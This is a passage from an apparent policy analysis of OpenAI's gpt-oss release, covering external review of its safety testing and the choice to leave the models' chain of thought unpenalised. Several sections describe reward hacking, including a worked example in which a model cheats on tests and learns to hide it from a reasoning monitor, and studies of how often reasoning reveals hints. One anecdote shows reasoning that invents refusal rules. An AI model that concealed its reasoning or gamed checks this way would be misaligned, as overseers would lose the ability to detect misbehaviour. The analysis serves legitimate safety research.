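To solve this problem, METR suggests that a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because developers keep adding tests, METR also suggests a practical compromise in which they update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before using them. OpenAI could easily have shown METR its thresholds without making them public, since METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement.

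OpenAI's defence that it judges holistically has some merit. Under a mechanical rule, OpenAI might have acted on the inflated scores from the early version of ProtocolQA, whereas the Preparedness Framework lets the Safety Advisory Group take such flaws into account. Holistic judgement also let OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

But this is an argument against treating the thresholds as binding, and it does not explain why OpenAI keeps them secret. A company can publish its thresholds and explain why it departed from them. If they are secret, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI followed or overrode them. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for deploying major models, though it may redact or summarise that reasoning to protect safety or intellectual property. For gpt-oss, it published the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion but little of the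 reasoning behind it.

The reply about a holistic process also confuses the overall risk of the release with whether the model has High capability. METR had asked about capability, which is a separate question under the framework. The paper by Wallace and colleagues uses the same words to describe how OpenAI judges overall risk. Available safeguards are clearly relevant to that judgment, but they should not affect whether a model has High capability.

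OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card discloses the thresholds the company used a year later, but not whether it had the same thresholds, or combined them the same way, in August 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, still refers to "pre-determined" performance levels and a "holistic judgment". It describes each level of biological risk in words and gives no test scores.

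### How much of the advice OpenAI followed

OpenAI and METR give different figures, partly because OpenAI counts the advice of all three reviewers and METR counts only its own.

| | OpenAI, for all reviewers | METR, for its own advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 |
| Implemented | 11 | 8 |
| High-urgency recommendations | 12 | 6 |
| High-urgency items implemented | 9 | 5, and 1 partly |

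Some of the figures are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five between them. But if METR made six of the 12 high-urgency recommendations, the other two must have made the remaining six, which is more than five. METR also writes that, according to the card, OpenAI incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows eight, and the card gives no separate figure for METR. The card's appendix lists ten implemented items, although OpenAI writes that it acted on 11.

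By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. It was apparently more willing to train the model harder than to test it in more ways. METR describes only its high-urgency recommendations, so readers can't tell which four tests OpenAI left out or whether they would have mattered.

### A methodology review compared with independent testing

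The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several kinds of outside assessment in its guide. In a methodology review, experts judge whether the tests measure what the developer claims. In replication, they rerun the developer's tests. In a holistic review, they examine whether the results justify the developer's conclusion about safety. Outsiders can also test the model with their own methods.

METR and Kang took part only in the methodology review. OpenAI does not report that anyone outside the company replicated its tests of the fine-tuned models, or that it asked outsiders for a holistic review. A holistic review would have been especially valuable because the scores were fairly uncontroversial, and much of the later disagreement was about whether they showed that gpt-oss was below High.

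OpenAI says it chose a methodology review because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run such large fine-tuning experiments. This is a good reason not to ask METR to repeat the training, but a weaker one for not letting outsiders test the fine-tuned model, since testing takes far less computing power. OpenAI did give SecureBio a fine-tuned model to test in biology, and it could have made a similar arrangement for hacking.

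SecureBio both advised OpenAI on the method and later tested the model that the method produced. It had also written the virology questions that OpenAI used in its own tests. This work gave SecureBio a good understanding of what it was testing, and neither role gave it an obvious reason to be lenient. But its review and its test results are not two fully independent checks, because if SecureBio had overlooked a weakness in the training when it reviewed the method, it might well have overlooked it again when it tested the model.

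Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company for dropping its earlier commitment to such testing, praised it for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback, and sharing which recommendations it had and had not adopted. In the same comments, which Mowshowitz quotes, he said he did not always follow OpenAI's rationale, "but it's great they share info".

The praise is largely deserved. Because OpenAI published its reasons, outsiders can see that its case against best-of-N was weak and its case for keeping ProtocolQA was fairly strong. But by its own count OpenAI did not act on 11 recommendations, and the card gives reasons for only the three that reviewers had marked as urgent. In its November account of the review, OpenAI wrote that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". METR confirms that it received such explanations, but the public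 does not know what the other eight recommendations were or why OpenAI did not act on them.

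## Why the chain of thought was left unrestricted

OpenAI's closed reasoning models show users a summary of their reasoning, but anyone who runs gpt-oss can read the full text. The difference confused some developers. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one asked why the API documentation had a field for full reasoning text when the models return only summaries, and then realised that gpt-oss gives full access.

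OpenAI decided against training the models to produce tidier reasoning that was fit for users to see, because it thought such training could make misbehaviour harder to detect. It could not have hidden the reasoning, since the models run on other people's machines.

### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning of its closed models

OpenAI explained its policy in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published that September to announce o1, its first reasoning model. It wrote that a chain of thought could let it "read the mind" of a model and, for example, look for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This requires the model to express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto them. It also did not want users to see the unaligned text that might result, so it hid the reasoning and showed a model-written summary instead.

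OpenAI gave two further reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought, user experience and competitive advantage. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the second reason to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on its reasoning text. He disliked the policy because, as a developer, he could no longer see how the model had handled a complex prompt. OpenAI admitted that hiding the text had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer.

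When OpenAI hid its models' reasoning from users, it had little reason to clean that reasoning up. For gpt-oss, it again left the reasoning unrestricted but no longer hid it. Developers now have to keep the raw text away from users, and competitors can read as much of it as they like.

### The three channels

The harmony format separates the reasoning from the answer by giving each message a channel. Suppose a travel app runs on gpt-oss, and a user asks whether to take an umbrella to Oslo tomorrow. The model might write this:

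| Channel | Text | Meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The user wants tomorrow's weather in Oslo. I need the forecast tool. The developer wants short answers. | The developer, and any monitor |
| Commentary | I'll check the forecast for Oslo. | The user |
| Commentary | A request to the forecast tool for Oslo, tomorrow | The app's software |
| Final | Yes, take one. It will probably rain after noon. | The user |

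The commentary channel is the least obvious of these because it carries both tool requests and short notes telling the user what the model is about to do. According to OpenAI's guide to the format, users should see these notes but not the chain of thought. But in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of the model-hosting site Hugging Face reported that the template for converting conversations into the harmony format, published there with gpt-oss-120b, did not match the guide on several points, including these notes.

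The channels are only labels. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, pointed out in August 2026 that reasoning traces "really are just text" and that an app's interface has to detect them. If the travel app ignored the labels, its users would see everything in the table. The reasoning might also be long, since OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning (roughly 15,000 words) per AIME problem.

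### How a penalty can teach concealment

OpenAI writes in the model card that it put no "direct optimization pressure" on either model's chain of thought. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning scores only the result, so it changes how the model reasons only by favouring reasoning that leads to better results. A developer would apply direct pressure by also scoring the reasoning, for example by subtracting points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat.

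Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can backfire. For example, a model might practise on programming tasks and earn one point for each program that passes the tests. It could solve a task honestly, or cheat by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. The developer then subtracts one point whenever the model's reasoning mentions a plan to cheat.

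| Behaviour | Tests passed | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The penalty makes open cheating the worst strategy, but honest work still gets less reward than silent cheating. If the model cheats silently, training will reinforce that. The developer would see suspicious reasoning disappear and might conclude that the cheating had stopped. The numbers in this example are invented. The penalty might work if the model could not cheat without first planning it in writing.

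OpenAI published a study of this problem in March 2025. In the card, the company says the study found that monitoring the chain of thought can help detect misbehaviour, but that models directly pressured not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and continue to misbehave. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the study argued that reasoning text can be informative enough for monitoring even when it does not perfectly reflect the model's internal computation.

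The card also cites *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper gives two reasons why reasoning text can reveal misbehaviour. The first, necessity, is that a model of the usual design can do only a limited number of steps in its internal calculations before it produces the next token, so it has to use the text as working memory for long problems. The second, propensity, is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack".

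The gpt-oss scores suggest that some tasks require much more reasoning than others. When OpenAI raised the larger model's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.4% to 92.5% without tools. Its score on MMLU, a set of college-level exam questions, rose only from 85.9% to 90.0%. The model needs long reasoning for competition mathematics but can answer most exam questions with much less. A harmful action that is as easy for the model as an exam question might leave little evidence in its reasoning.

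OpenAI went further than the position paper recommends. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring, but they do not call for a ban on training the chain of thought. They think some such training might make models reason more safely, and that a developer could reasonably accept slightly worse monitoring to get a much better-behaved model. They also recommend that developers publish measurements of how well monitoring works, once credible tests exist. The gpt-oss card has no such measurement, although it came out only weeks after the paper.

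### Whether deliberative alignment counts as pressure

OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests through deliberative alignment, which trains a model on reasoning that cites the company's safety policies. This seems to conflict with its claim that it left the chain of thought unrestricted. The same tension appeared earlier in the o1 announcement, where OpenAI wrote that "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" was an effective way to teach a model values, and a few paragraphs later that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought.

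The two statements are compatible if the promise concerns only rewards and penalties. A model can learn from examples of good reasoning in one stage of training and then, in reinforcement learning, receive rewards only for its answers. The gpt-oss announcement mentions both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not describe the fine-tuning examples. If those examples included reasoning about safety policies, OpenAI did shape the chain of thought, though in a less risky way than in the programming example above, because the model learns to imitate the reasoning it is shown. Penalizing bad thoughts would instead reinforce any change that keeps them out of the text, including concealment.

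The card's phrase "direct optimization pressure" can be read as referring to rewards. OpenAI's claim in the announcement that it put no "direct supervision" on the chain of thought is harder to defend, because imitating examples is supervised training by definition. Elsewhere, the announcement refers more narrowly to supervision "for aligning the CoT", but teaching a model to reason about safety rules arguably counts as that too.

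Users soon noticed signs of safety training in the reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes one who typed in song lyrics and found that gpt-oss listed many other songs in its reasoning but avoided the right one, apparently so as not to reproduce lyrics. Another posted a line of reasoning that said the model must refuse to "simulate or emulate a specific named brain scan". These are anecdotes, but they suggest that gpt-oss tends to reason about rules, including some that may not exist. A monitor should therefore not treat such reasoning as strong evidence that the model is behaving well.

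OpenAI also promised to avoid only *direct* pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues explain that rewarding a model for good-looking answers can affect its reasoning too, because largely the same weights produce both. They also say that training a model to reason more briefly shapes its reasoning, and warn that a penalty on length could make it skip important steps. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to write more at higher levels of reasoning effort, but does not explain how.

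The documents support the claim that OpenAI did not reward or penalize the models for the content of their reasoning, but they don't show that safety training left the reasoning unaffected. Outsiders cannot check either point because OpenAI has not published its training recipe.

### The warning to developers

OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users because it can contain false statements and language that the company's policies would not allow in an answer. In the announcement, OpenAI adds that the reasoning may include information the model was told to leave out of its answer.

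The announcement illustrates this with an example in which the model must never use the word "5" in any form and should use a decimal between 4 and 5 instead. Asked to count to five, gpt-oss-120b counts to four and ends with "about 4.9". The user then asks what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". In its reasoning, the model writes "five" several times and works through ways to avoid the word. Its answer describes the number just before six and gives its value as about 4.73. OpenAI comments that the model robustly follows such instructions in its output but often explicitly disobeys them in its chain of thought.

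The example is harmless, but the forbidden word could have been a password or a customer's medical details. A developer who tested only the answers might think the secret was safe, then reveal it by adding a button that shows the model's reasoning. The example also shows why the reasoning is useful to a monitor. Someone who read only the answer might think the model had made a mistake, but the reasoning contains the right word and shows that the model withheld it on instruction.

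The warning appears in the card under the heading "Hallucinated chains of thought", although most of that passage is about monitoring. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the reasoning contains invented or policy-breaking content. The hallucination rates in the next part of the card measure wrong answers to factual questions, so developers cannot use them to estimate how much of the reasoning needs filtering.

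OpenAI could probably have estimated how often the reasoning was unsafe with little extra work. It already had a model that graded answers in difficult conversations against its policies, and could have run it on the reasoning too. If the reasoning were unsafe in 2% of ordinary conversations, a small company might accept a simple filter, but at 30%, hiding the text altogether would be wiser. The card also does not recommend a particular filter or summariser.

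Korbak and colleagues were unsure whether developers should make reasoning visible to users. Users could spot and report problems, but developers might come under legal and reputational pressure to train the reasoning to "look safe", which could make it useless for monitoring. OpenAI's advance warning to treat the raw text as unfit for the public may reduce that pressure, but this depends on thousands of developers following the advice.

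### Anyone can apply the pressure later

Mowshowitz called OpenAI's restraint "virtuous" but objected that people who build on gpt-oss need not do the same. He worried about what would happen if they trained directly on the reasoning and saw their benchmark scores improve in the short term. A company could do this without understanding the risk, for example by penalising rude or embarrassing reasoning so that it could show the text to customers.

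OpenAI cannot stop developers from penalising the model's reasoning when they retrain it, but its decision still has some value. A developer who wants to monitor gpt-oss can start from a model whose reasoning nobody has penalised, and researchers can compare the original with retrained versions to see what the penalties change. If OpenAI had itself penalised the reasoning, outsiders would have had no unpenalised version to compare, and it might be hard to restore reasoning that the model had learned to conceal.

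In the announcement, OpenAI also mentions that developers could monitor the chain of thought for misuse. A company can read the reasoning to check whether its customers are seeking dangerous help, but this has the same limit as gpt-oss-safeguard, since malicious users would not monitor themselves.

Large developers have also found the rule hard to keep. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders could see the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the accident did not harm monitoring. The review mentions that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6. Neither case involves gpt-oss, but both show that a company can intend to leave the reasoning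 alone and still fail. The card reports OpenAI's decision but does not describe any check that training followed it.

More recent work suggests that some kinds of pressure may even help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports on training meant to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. On a set of short programming problems, the share of cases that a monitor detected rose from 1.4% to about 37%. Most of that gain remained when the researchers removed copied text from the reasoning. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On GPQA Diamond, a monitorability score rose from 3.48 to 3.65 out of 4, and on a set of ethical dilemmas, another measure rose from 15% to 19%, well within its margin of error.

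These results don't contradict OpenAI's March 2025 finding, because penalizing bad thoughts gives the model a reason to write less about what it is doing, while this training rewards it for writing more informatively. The results do suggest that putting no pressure on the chain of thought is a cautious default rather than the best possible policy, and that someone who retrains gpt-oss could make it either easier or harder to monitor.

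### Copying through the reasoning text

Mowshowitz's other objection was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning text is especially valuable for this because it shows the steps as well as the answer. A rival could have gpt-oss solve a million mathematics problems, discard the wrong solutions and train its own model on the rest. Mowshowitz thought that raw reasoning from such a cheap and capable model would make good training data much cheaper. This was one reason he expected Chinese companies to copy gpt-oss.

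The risk that rivals would copy the models' reasoning is an argument against publishing the weights more than against leaving the reasoning unrestricted. If OpenAI had trained the models to write polite, policy-compliant reasoning, rivals could have copied that instead. Even if the models had shown no reasoning, rivals could have collected unlimited answers and studied the weights. Rivals could also already copy the reasoning of other open models, such as DeepSeek R1. gpt-oss added reasoning in the style of OpenAI's closed models, whose reasoning the company had withheld since 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

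Mowshowitz himself offered the counterargument that nobody would bother to copy the models if they were not good enough. He worried that they might be strong where distillation is useful but too weak elsewhere to get much practical use.

His argument was a forecast made within days of the release. The later success of Chinese models is consistent with it, but Chinese companies could also have made their own improvements or learned from other models. Better evidence would be a developer's account of training on gpt-oss's outputs, or a rival model that reproduced gpt-oss's distinctive patterns of reasoning. Developers seldom publish their training data, and the Apache licence allows this kind of training, so a company could do it without anyone noticing or having grounds to complain.

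### How informative the reasoning is

If OpenAI's decision worked, the reasoning should reveal what influences the model. Young tested this in March 2026 on gpt-oss-120b and eleven other open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with one that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributed this answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key.

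If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the case as influenced and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. There were 10,276 influenced cases across the twelve models, and the figures below are percentages of influenced cases.

| How often the model acknowledged the hint | gpt-oss-120b | All twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| In its reasoning, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9 | 69.7 |
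| In its reasoning, judged by keywords and a panel of three models | 94.7 | 82.6 |
| In its reasoning, for hints about an earlier conversation | 16.7 | 35.5 |
| In its reasoning, by keywords alone | 93.0 | 87.5 |
| In its answer, by keywords alone | 0.0 | 28.6 |

By the main measure, gpt-oss-120b came second to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which scored 89.9%. Its reasoning was short, with a median of 951 tokens, so a monitor would not have to read much. The two methods of judging differ by almost ten points, probably because keyword matching can count any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the answer depended on it. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to monitoring.

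The absolute rates depend heavily on the method. Chen and colleagues had earlier used the same six types of hint and found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged them 39% of the time, but Young got 74.8% for the same model. Young attributes the difference partly to Young's hints being more explicit, which may make them easier for a model to mention. The ranking of gpt-oss against the other models is more reliable than the 84.9% figure, because all twelve models received the same hints.

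The low score for hints about an earlier conversation, 16.7%, is worrying but rests on limited data. These hints influenced only 650 answers across all twelve models, or about 54 per model, and some of those answers would have changed by chance. If the extra text alone made a model change 6% of its 498 answers, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, then in about ten of the 54 cases the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Chance probably cannot explain a score this low, though. Overall, the models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure, so a monitor may be better at catching blatant misconduct than subtle bias.

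gpt-oss-120b never acknowledged a hint in its answer, by the keyword measure. Young takes the gap between reasoning and answers across the models as a sign that they suppress what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation may account for some of it. The prompt asked for exactly one of four options, which gives a model little reason to explain itself, and gpt-oss had learned to put its reasoning on a separate channel. In either case, a user who sees only the answer would not know that a hint had changed it. OpenAI's advice to keep raw reasoning from users is sensible, but it also hides this information from them, so a developer needs a monitor or a good summary to make use of it.

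Researchers also disagree about what such tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. In its tests, which used gpt-oss-20b only as a judge, this kind of measure classified at least 80% of cases as unfaithful for every model and type of hint. If the argument is right, an unmentioned hint is weaker evidence of concealment than it appears, and Young's figures may understate how informative gpt-oss's reasoning is.

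A high score on hint tests may also be weak evidence about more serious misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues point out that most tests of this kind use simple questions and do not distinguish what a model has to write down from what it merely tends to write down. gpt-oss needs the least written reasoning for tasks like exam questions. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A more relevant test for gpt-oss would give it long programming tasks with an opportunity to cheat and measure how often its reasoning reveals the cheating.
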